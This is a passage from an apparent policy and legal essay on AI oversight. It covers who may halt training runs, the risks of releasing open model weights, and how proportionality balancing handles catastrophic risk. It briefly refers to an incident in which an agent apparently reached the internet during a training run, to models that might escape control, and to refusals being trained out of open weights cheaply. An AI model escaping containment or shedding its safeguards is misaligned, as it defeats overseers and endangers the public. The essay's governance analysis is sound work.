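Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different groups, with nothing to connect them. Companies build the systems and decide whether to use them. Independent evaluators can warn the public but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. A model may have a working off switch that nobody uses, because the people who understand the danger lack the authority to act, while those who have it also have a reason to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the company cannot be the only judge of whether its system is safe enough.

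They want companies to start with publication, which one company can do without waiting for the others. The company would name the person who can stop a system, say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power, and publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long it takes to check them. They would rather a company write "we have not yet stopped anything" than describe a process. Publication alone does not reduce the incentive to race, as they more or less accept by calling it a start. Contracts would later give an outsider the power to stop a system, and laws would then make the arrangement permanent.

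One objection to outside control is that outsiders know less and act more slowly, and the September incident supports it. OpenAI's staff could stop the run within hours, while Florida's request for oversight remained undecided for longer than the pause lasted. A regulator who had to read a technical report before acting would be too late to stop an agent that was already on the internet.

However, insiders do not always know more. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, and Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. Insiders who know about a problem do not always act quickly either. The September run continued for more than two hours after a reviewer had seen the alert. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. Outsiders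 could similarly help set the conditions for a stop, while software or the company's staff carried it out. The outsiders would not need to act quickly, but they would need to know enough to choose sensible conditions.

The reply is weakest on whether to restart a run. Once training has stopped, waiting a few more days costs the company money but adds little danger, and it gives evaluators time to test the fixes. OpenAI could have asked METR and Redwood to test them before it resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, the two groups still had not verified the fixes for the flaws they had found themselves. The best arrangement is probably to let staff stop a run immediately but require an outside body to agree before it resumes.

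A company could accept this arrangement by contract, and the state would not have to justify an interference because the company would be exercising its own freedom. If each company signed separately with an evaluator that judged only that company's safeguards, rivals would not be agreeing with each other to slow down. An evaluator that set a common pace for all of them would be legally riskier, because a court might treat it as a go-between for a cartel.

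The contract would also have to protect the evaluator from the company it evaluates. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside evaluators to be neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even if they work in its building. An industry fund could pay them, and a fixed term would stop a company from dismissing an evaluator for refusing to approve a restart. But the company could still decline to renew the contract, and a competitor could decline to sign one, so binding the whole industry would eventually require a law.

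## Releasing model weights that cannot be recalled

Pauses, shutdown orders and outside vetoes work only while somebody controls the model. If Alder's developer sells access and regrets it, the company can suspend the model and restore it later. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that other people have made. Wrongly releasing a model is therefore irreversible, while a developer that wrongly withholds one can still publish it later.

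### What people gain from a release

In June 2026, businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it for nearly three weeks because of a letter from the Commerce Department. A firm running a downloaded model on its own computers could have kept using it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists among the benefits of open weights that the provider cannot change or retire a model its users hold. This protects a hospital from a sudden shutdown, but it also means the provider cannot take the model away from a criminal who has downloaded it.

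Open models also tend to be cheap. According to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. When AISI ran long simulated attacks on a corporate network, each run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far. Low prices help attackers as well as schools and small firms.

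Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Each is probably right about different victims, since Hugging Face, unlike a small hospital, has skilled engineers on call.

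A clinic that must keep patient records on its own premises needs a copy of the model's weights, but a researcher who studies the inside of a model may manage with supervised access. A law that bans downloading weights can therefore preserve much of the research benefit of releasing them, but hardly any of the privacy benefit.

### Evidence of misuse

In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A study from the same month, listed in *Open-weight models* by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, found that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

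Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, using less than $200 of computing power. Safeguards also barely hindered AISI when it tested much newer open models in 2026. A safety test of the published version therefore reveals little about the altered versions that criminals will run.

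None of this shows how much harm the releases added. The hackers who used DeepSeek's model might have done almost as well with another open model or a stolen account for a closed one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for developing better safeguards but says it is unclear how much more risk open models will pose than closed ones. In 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The evidence of misuse is now stronger, but it still mostly lacks comparisons with other tools.

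### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. If existing tools lead to an expected 100 serious attacks a year and the release would raise that to 103, its marginal risk is three attacks a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends considering marginal risk so that restrictions stay in proportion to the risk.

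The weight formula already requires something similar, since harm that would happen anyway does not count in the government's favor. Suppose a law delays the release of Alder's weights by six months, a moderate interference (2). If the weights would give criminals a seriously harmful new ability (4), on plausible evidence (1/2), then W is 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, so the legislature may impose the delay. If an equally capable model is already public, the delay prevents only light harm (1). W is then 2 / (1 × 1/2) = 4, so the delay is clearly unconstitutional.

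OpenAI made such a comparison before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, then compared them with existing models, including open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave added harm more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were public. OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look worse. The company still found that gpt-oss would add at most slightly to what open models could already do in biology.

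Few developers are this careful. Tse and colleagues say most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The choice of comparison also matters. The fair one is with tools that criminals can use without anyone stopping them. A closed model's host can monitor a criminal and close the account, so the existence of a closed model that can do everything Alder can doesn't show that publishing Alder's weights adds nothing.

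### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk works well for judging a single release but not a series, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack using public tools is 1%, each new open model adds half a percentage point, and a regulator approves any release that adds less than one point. The regulator would approve all of the next 20 models, and the yearly chance would rise to 11% without anyone having decided that 11% was acceptable.

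The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says a company or regulator must first set a level of risk it will tolerate. With a ceiling of 5%, the regulator in the example would approve eight models and refuse the ninth. Better defences can also allow more releases. If hospitals repaired their systems and the yearly chance fell by two points, the regulator could approve four more models.

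A ceiling is hard to apply because nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe to within half a percentage point. It also raises a question of fairness, since the ninth developer must hold back a model no more dangerous than the eight already released. But those eight have used up the risk the public was willing to bear, and the ninth would add to it.

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 combines moving baselines with fixed limits. It covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company classifies each model separately in each area. Before publishing any model, it tests the model without the safeguards that protect its hosted service.

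| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the frontier | Also analyse the company's red lines, reduce the risks, get approval and consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Also document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

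Each time DeepSeek publishes an L2 model, it becomes the strongest open model, and all weaker models move down to L1. A model can also drop from L3 to L2 without becoming any safer, because an American company has launched a better one. Classifying models relative to each other is reasonable at the lowest tier, because withholding a model that is weaker than one already public protects almost nobody. At the higher tiers, red lines need to be specific and fixed, because they prevent small increases in risk from gradually adding up to a dangerous one.

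Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek's own ethics committee, which has at least seven members, must approve the publication of weights at L2 and above. The members come from management, safety, law, policy, products and other departments, and outside experts join when the committee thinks it necessary. The company records the evidence for an L3 release internally, so outsiders may have no way to check it.

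European rules also contain a baseline that shifts as open models improve. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary and helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Its security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft, does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible for each model, since a thief gains little from stealing something worse than a free alternative, but each strong open release extends it to more closed models.

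### How much time a restriction buys

If one developer holds back its weights, another may soon release the weights of an equally capable model. How long this takes depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

| Measurement | Subject | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
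| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used only a small set of networks and could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not carry out a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders, which well-protected real networks have.

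The true lag may be longer than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often reach open models through outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions. The US government's testing body, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

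The lag may not stay constant, either. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will repeat them. Epoch's October figure concerns GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August. A lag of six or seven months would put that model level with closed models from January or February, so the best open model had probably not yet matched the April jump.

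Suppose Alder equals the best closed models at hacking and a law forbids its developer to publish the weights. On these figures, the law keeps that level of ability from becoming widely available for perhaps four to seven months. After that, the ban still disadvantages Alder's users but no longer stops many attackers. If Alder is weaker than the strongest open model, the ban does not delay the spread of that ability. Restrictions are therefore most useful for the most capable models, which fits Tse and colleagues' view that releases above the closed frontier need the most intensive checks.

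Several months can be valuable. AISI calls them preparation time, during which defenders with access to closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. This works for software that updates itself overnight, but much less well for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in ten years. AISI's figures also do not cover biological weapons, where preparing a defence may take years.

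The lag also depends on which developers are restricted. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) says Chinese models, especially open ones, seem to have caught up with foreign rivals or pulled ahead. A ban that applied only to American developers would therefore leave many of the leading open developers free to publish. But those developers are becoming more cautious. According to Ding and Anderson, China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and models it considers "world-leading" could face limits on deployment abroad. Alibaba has released its latest flagship model without the weights. If the leading open developers all withhold their weights, the lag will grow, and each restriction will provide more time than today's measurements suggest.

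### Copies beyond the law's reach

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on developers who release their models openly. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

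The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model, as the developer of a closed model must. But training computation is a poor guide to this danger. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023 and only about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 in 2026. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general ability and GPT-4 scores 126, so the presumption would cover only the weaker model. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities, but designation does little good unless it comes before the release. California's SB 53, with a threshold ten times higher, would cover neither model.

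If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw an open model, the developer can take down its download page, and websites and cloud companies in Europe would probably remove their copies too, but copies on private computers would keep running. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Criminal law still applies to someone who attacks a hospital with an altered copy, but no one has a duty to monitor the copy or switch it off.

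Shutdown laws do not solve this, because SB 1047 would not have covered downloaded copies, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not either, according to its sponsor. No developer could obey an order to shut down copies on other people's computers, but leaving those copies out means the heaviest duties apply to the models that are easiest to stop. The Next Web reported that, as of August 2026, the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking ability also left out open models. A developer that found these duties expensive could avoid some of them by publishing its weights.

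A law must apply before publication to have much effect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public, so the controls that stopped Fable 5 would do little against a published model. An American rule against publishing would face a free speech challenge, although Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme with proper safeguards.

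### Staged access, delay and withheld abilities

A permanent ban on a release would have to pass the necessity step of the proportionality test. The main milder alternatives are staged access, a delay, and a release without certain dangerous abilities.

In staged access, a developer gives approved people access before anyone else. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes letting anyone download modest models for learning, requiring researchers and businesses to identify themselves to use stronger ones, and limiting frontier models, whose weights would stay private, to vetted organisations. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would set the tiers.

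Giving weights only to approved researchers is risky because a single leak undoes the restriction. Meta released its first Llama model this way in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Researchers could instead work on the company's servers, but the company could then monitor its critics' work and end their access. A university or public institute could hold a secure copy, which would protect researchers from the company but add another place where the weights might be stolen.

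A delay preserves more of the benefits, because everyone eventually gets the model. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. In return, they would get the antitrust protection that many of them want for cooperating on security. The schedule would help businesses plan, but companies would have a strong interest in passing the risk tests because their legal protection would depend on publishing, so the evaluators would need real independence.

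The value of delaying a release depends on what people do in the meantime. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. If nobody repairs anything during a delay, it mostly postpones the harm. A delay as long as the current lag makes a release harmless only if other developers publish without waiting, so that other open models have caught up by then. If all developers adopt the same delay, the capabilities of publicly available models rise more slowly, which gives everyone more time.

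Some developers remove abilities instead. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek may also limit particular abilities, delay the release or publish a different version if it cannot show a sufficient safety margin.

How long such a limit lasts depends on how the developer imposes it. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous material it has learned still has the knowledge, while a model that never read the material has to be taught it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge and performed about as well on other subjects. They could still use dangerous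 information included in a request, so the method doesn't stop an attacker who already has the right documents.

Filtering works better for biology than for hacking. Most users of a general model never need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers constantly need to find flaws in code, and finding a flaw in order to fix it is also much of the work of exploiting it. By Anthropic's account, the disputed bypass of Fable 5 was a repair request of this kind. Delaying release works better for hacking, because software companies can fix flaws within months, while there is no comparable fix for the human body's vulnerability to pathogens.

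These differences change the balance. Assume again that plausible evidence (1/2) suggests the weights would give attackers a seriously harmful new ability (4). A permanent ban is a serious interference (4), so W is 2 and the ban fails. A six-month delay is a moderate interference (2), so W is 1 and the two sides tie. If researchers can study the model during the delay, the interference might be light (1), which would lower W to 1/2 and justify the delay. For a dangerous hacking model, a government could therefore defend a delay that includes research access and advance warning to the makers of vulnerable software. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a six-month delay would achieve little, and it would be better to first require the developer to publish a version that never learned how to give that help.

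## Where balancing fails for catastrophic risks

In 1979 an American court had to rule on a magazine article that, like a set of model weights, nobody could recall once it was published. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Using public sources, he wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. Officials asked the editors to remove the technical parts, the editors refused, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act.

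### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He called this difference a "disparity of risk" and issued a preliminary injunction against the technical parts. As far as he knew, it was the first injunction of its kind in American history.

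Warren did not think disaster was certain. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but that it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and finish sooner. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test, so he doubted the information was as easy to obtain as the magazine claimed. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

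The case ended without a ruling from a higher court. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that other newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979. The injunction had delayed the information's release by less than six months. Experts dispute whether any new country has built a hydrogen bomb since, so it is unclear whether the spread that the government feared has happened. That is only weak evidence that Warren was wrong, because a disaster with a one-in-twenty chance of happening usually does not happen.

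In *The Broadening Of The Pentagon Papers Standard*, Bennett (1980) objected that Warren had accepted speculative harm. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that a court may stop publication only if publication will "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren said the government had met this test, but he left out "surely" when he summarized it.

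Bennett is right that Warren lowered the standard. But nobody could prove in advance that an article would surely lead to nuclear war, so her standard would allow publication even when catastrophe was likely. The disparity of risk in Warren's reasoning, however, exists no matter how improbable annihilation is, so a judge who relied on it alone would have to approve nearly any restriction once an official said annihilation was possible.

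The weight formula should avoid both extremes, because weak evidence reduces a grave danger's weight without eliminating it. In this case, however, its answer depends on how the interference with the magazine's rights is described. Warren wrote that an injunction would curtail those rights in a "drastic and substantial" way, which sounds serious (4). He also found that it would not substantially harm the defendants, which sounds light (1). If the danger is serious, the evidence plausible and the abstract weights equal, the first description gives W = 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, so the magazine wins. The second gives W = 1 / (4 × 1/2) = 1/2, so the government wins. This difficulty in grading an interference is familiar, but catastrophic risks also create problems that careful grading cannot solve.

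### A hundred deaths and eight billion

An industrial accident that kills a hundred people is a serious harm, so it scores 4. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, 80 million times as many, and it also scores 4 because the scale has no higher grade.

The indefinite ban on frontier training failed with W at 2 on plausible evidence, and it gets the same score whether the danger is an accident that kills a hundred people or human extinction. So a legislature that may not impose the ban to prevent the accident may not impose it to prevent extinction either.

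A defender of the formula could argue that constitutions protect principles rather than totals, and that each person's life already matters as much as anything can to that person. This is a good reason not to give a single death a low grade, but it does not explain why eight billion deaths should justify no more restriction than a hundred. Extinction would also end every freedom weighed against safety, including the developer's, and the right to publish would become "moot", as Warren put it.

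The obvious fix is a finer scale. On Alexy's nine-grade scale, a judge could put the accident at the bottom of the serious range (64) and extinction at the top (256), so the formula would rank them correctly. Extinction would still weigh only four times as much as the accident, but a correct ranking is enough to decide many cases.

Finer grades also help developers. The three-grade scale gives a score of 4 to both a three-year halt to training and a permanent worldwide ban on advanced computing, although the ban takes far more from far more people. A finer scale can score the ban higher. The ceiling therefore comes from the three-grade scale, and a court could remove it by adding grades, without giving up balancing.

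### How the choice of scale decides a case

The repair has a side effect when the evidence is weak. Suppose the legislature orders Alder's developer to pause training for six months because the next model might escape control and kill everyone. The pause is certain to happen and is a moderate interference. The abstract weights are equal, and the court rates the extinction claim "not evidently false", the lowest grade of reliability. The table shows the result on three versions of the scale.

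| Grades of severity | Grades of evidence | Calculation | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Three | 2 / (4 × 1/4) | 2 | The freedom wins |
| Nine | Three | 16 / (256 × 1/4) | 1/4 | The pause stands |
| Nine | Nine | 16 / (256 × 1/128) | 8 | The freedom wins |

On the three-grade scale, extinction outweighs a moderate interference by a factor of two, and the weakest evidence divides extinction's weight by four, so the pause fails. On the nine-grade scale, extinction outweighs the same interference by a factor of 16, so the pause passes even after the division by four. The last row also refines the evidence scale, which Alexy said was possible, though he did not give the values. If the values follow the same pattern as the severity grades, they run from 1 to 1/256, and the middle of the lowest third is 1/128. The pause then fails by a wider margin than on the three-grade scale.

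The model, the danger and the pause are the same in every row. No constitution specifies how many grades a judge should use, so a judge who picks the scale after seeing the results is choosing which side wins.

The formula also uses one factor for both how well supported a claim is and how probable the harm is. Suppose astronomers have excellent evidence that an asteroid has a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying humanity. Suppose also that AI researchers think a training run has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, based on arguments that are hard to confirm by testing. A judge who grades only the quality of the evidence gives the asteroid 1 and the training run 1/4. On the three-grade scale, a moderate restriction then passes for the asteroid (W = 1/2) and fails for the training run (W = 2), although the training run is a million times as likely to destroy humanity.

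A defender can answer by giving life a higher abstract weight than the freedom to do business. Warren made a similar move when he wrote of a "hierarchy of values" among rights, since people must be alive to use any of the others. If business freedom has an abstract weight of 1 and life has 4, the first row of the table becomes:

W = (2 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1/2

The extra weight justifies the pause even on the simple scale. But it applies to every threat to life, so it does not distinguish a hundred deaths from extinction. It also cancels out when a court gives the restricted freedom the highest abstract weight too, as it might for a researcher's freedom to publish.

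A separate factor for probability would be a better repair, because the formula would no longer treat a remote danger as if it were a poorly documented one. But the result would still depend on the scale chosen for the grades. Any method that multiplies grades of severity by grades of evidence must set how much a step in one counts against a step in the other, and judges have no way to discover the right rate. Adding more grades would not solve this problem, which affects any weighing by grades and can be avoided only by using real quantities.

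### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

The simplest way to weigh a catastrophic risk numerically is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. A one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths then counts as 8,000 expected deaths, the same as a disaster certain to kill 8,000 people. A regulator could use that figure to justify very harsh measures. Even a one-in-a-billion chance counts as eight deaths. If the regulator also counts people who would otherwise be born, say a hundred trillion of them, the one-in-a-billion chance counts as 100,000 lost lives.

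It would be even worse to keep Alexy's three grades of evidence but remove the ceiling on harm. The lowest grade is 1/4, so a barely credible story about extinction would count as much as two billion certain deaths.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if it would give up any certain benefit for any chance, however small, of a large enough gain. Suppose one expert tells a regulator that training Alder has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, or 8,000 expected deaths. Another says there is a one-in-500,000 chance that Alder would find a defence against a plague that would otherwise kill everyone, or 16,000 expected lives saved. A regulator who weighs expected lives must then allow the training because of two probabilities that nobody can check. The ordinary effects on hospitals, customers and researchers are too small to change the decision.

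Enormous harms can leave cost-benefit analysis without an answer. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) proved this under certain assumptions, in a result known as the dismal theorem. People have never observed the worst outcomes of warming, so past data can't establish how likely they are, and estimates depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. This uncertainty gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of ever more extreme outcomes falls only slowly. In the standard economic model, a loss also does more harm the poorer people already are, and this harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows fast enough relative to the fall in probability, the expected loss is infinite.

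In a simplified example, a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a probability of 1/10, and each further disaster is ten times as deadly as the one before but only one-fifth as likely. The expected deaths are 100, 200, 400 and so on, so the total grows for as long as worse disasters are possible. If each further disaster were instead one-twentieth as likely as the one before, the expected deaths would be 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the total would never exceed 200.

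The economist William Nordhaus put the condition into a short formula. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, lets α stand for how strongly people dislike a fall in consumption and k for how quickly the probability shrinks as consumption c approaches zero. Near zero, the harm behaves like c^(1−α) and its probability like c^k, so their product behaves like c^(k+1−α). The expected loss is finite only if:

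k + 2 − α > 0

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, the left side is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman's result therefore requires both a fat tail and a strong enough dislike of extreme loss.

Weitzman estimated that if governments tightened their climate policies only gradually, there was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". To get a finite answer, he put a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as regulators put a value on preventing one death. The results then depend on that value, which he thought was "presumably very big". He also wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that analysts who left out the extreme outcomes would have to explain why those outcomes did not matter.

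Nordhaus replied that the infinite loss comes from an unrealistic assumption. On Weitzman's assumptions, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact is one in ten billion or unimaginably smaller. Real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive, so Nordhaus would treat the loss of everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

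He also checked the evidence and found that data on ancient climates put an upper limit on how strongly temperatures respond to greenhouse gases, and that past economic collapses did not follow a distribution with a fat enough tail. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", though he accepted that extreme outcomes sometimes matter greatly. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, had already said that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman (2011) answered later criticism by saying that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them.

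For AI, the strongest part of Nordhaus's reply is his point that the value at stake is finite. Eight billion deaths is a finite loss, so a calculation limited to people alive today always has an answer. His historical evidence does not apply to AI, because there is no record of earlier encounters between humans and more capable machines from which to derive an upper limit.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem describes a danger, not a policy. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one policy over another. A regulator should therefore count only the part of the danger that a restriction removes. If rivals would still train similar models, so that pausing Alder reduced a one-in-a-million danger by a tenth, the pause would save 800 expected lives, not 8,000.

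Another proposed fix is discounting, which can apply to time or to probability. Economists often give future harms less weight than present ones. At 3% a year, a harm 200 years away gets about 1/370 of the weight of a present one, but a harm ten years away loses only about a quarter of its weight, so discounting for time has little effect on a danger expected soon. It also leaves an already infinite sum infinite. Many people also think a death matters as much in one century as in another.

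Discounting for probability means treating any chance below a threshold as zero. This keeps the regulator from basing decisions on made-up numbers, but it can hide a large risk. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and companies carry out a thousand training runs, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone. The regulator would treat the risk from each run as zero, even though the runs together have about a one-in-2,000 chance of killing everyone, which amounts to four million expected deaths.

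Nordhaus suggests a more practical check, which he illustrates with rules for building near an earthquake fault. An analyst first ignores earthquakes with a yearly chance below 1%, then below 0.1%, then below 0.01%, and sees whether the recommended distance from the fault changes. If it settles at about 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes don't matter, but if it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, they determine the answer. A regulator could test a proposed limit on AI training the same way. If the recommendation keeps changing, the regulator at least knows that it depends on guesses about the least likely outcomes.

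The charge of fanaticism applies only when the probability is tiny. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and acting on a 1% chance is ordinary prudence. Some people who build frontier models give much higher figures, such as Amodei's 25% for a very bad outcome. Anyone who dismisses concern about AI risk as fanaticism must therefore show that the probability is tiny. Most of the disputed estimates are poorly supported but not tiny.

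Alexy's formula puts a ceiling on how much any harm can weigh. This prevents fanaticism, in which remote possibilities of enormous harm dominate the decision, but it also makes the formula treat extinction like an industrial accident. Removing the ceiling lets the formula account for the scale of a disaster but also allows fanaticism. An intermediate ceiling reduces both problems, but someone has to choose where to set it. The dilemma is inherent in balancing because it arises whenever someone weighs the size of a harm against its probability.

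### Twenty acceptable risks

Suppose 20 developers apply, one after another, to release a model, and each release has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). After 69 releases, a catastrophe is more likely than not. A regulator who decides on each release separately can therefore accept a total risk that it would never approve in a single decision, even if it measures each release's full risk and never lets earlier releases shift the baseline.

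Using the formula for each application separately does not help. Delaying one release is a moderate interference (2). If the evidence (1/4) of a serious harm (4) is the weakest possible, W is 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2, so the developer wins all 20 times.

The 18% figure assumes that the risks are independent. Misuse risks are close to independent when each new model gives criminals a different ability. But the 1% might instead be the probability that a single theory, which applies equally to all 20 models, is true. If the theory is true, the first release causes the catastrophe, and if it is false, no release does, so the total risk stays at 1%. A regulator therefore needs to know why the experts estimated 1% for each model. Several safe releases are reassuring only if the later models are no more capable than the earlier ones.

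Restrictions also accumulate. The *Progressive* injunction followed a 1972 ruling against a former CIA agent who wanted to publish secrets, and Bennett's deeper worry was that each case made the next one easier for the government. Warren acknowledged this danger when he wrote that lawmakers can destroy a free press by "slow nibbling".

The natural fix is cumulative review, which weighs the whole series of releases at once. On Alexy's three-grade scale, this weakens the regulator's case. Refusing all 20 releases is a serious interference, so the numerator rises from 2 to 4. The harm was already at the highest grade, so W also rises from 2 to 4, even though the probability of harm has grown from 1% for one release to 18% for all 20. Cumulative review works only if the formula also includes a factor for probability.

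With that factor, a legislature or an agency could compare the benefits of 20 models with an 18% risk. This would still be difficult for a court, which usually hears one developer's complaint and sees evidence about one model. Accumulation is therefore mainly a problem with deciding case by case, and balancing can avoid it if the body doing the weighing is responsible for the whole series of models.

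### Errors that leave no later case

Balancing can usually tolerate mistakes because people learn from them. If a court wrongly strikes down a warning on cigarette packets, more people fall ill, researchers record it, and legislators return with better evidence. Later judges can then revise the ruling. After extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. The weight formula has no variable for reversibility, so it gives the same score to a loss that people can reverse next year and an equally severe loss that lasts forever.

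Economists have a concept for what the formula leaves out. The option value of waiting is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose a company can train Alder's successor now or in a year. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe and brings benefits worth 150, and a 10% chance that it causes a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value of training now is:

0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 35

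The result is positive, so an ordinary comparison of benefits and harms favours training. But suppose a year of tests would reveal whether the model is safe, and the delay costs 20. The company would then train only a safe model:

0.9 × 150 − 20 = 115

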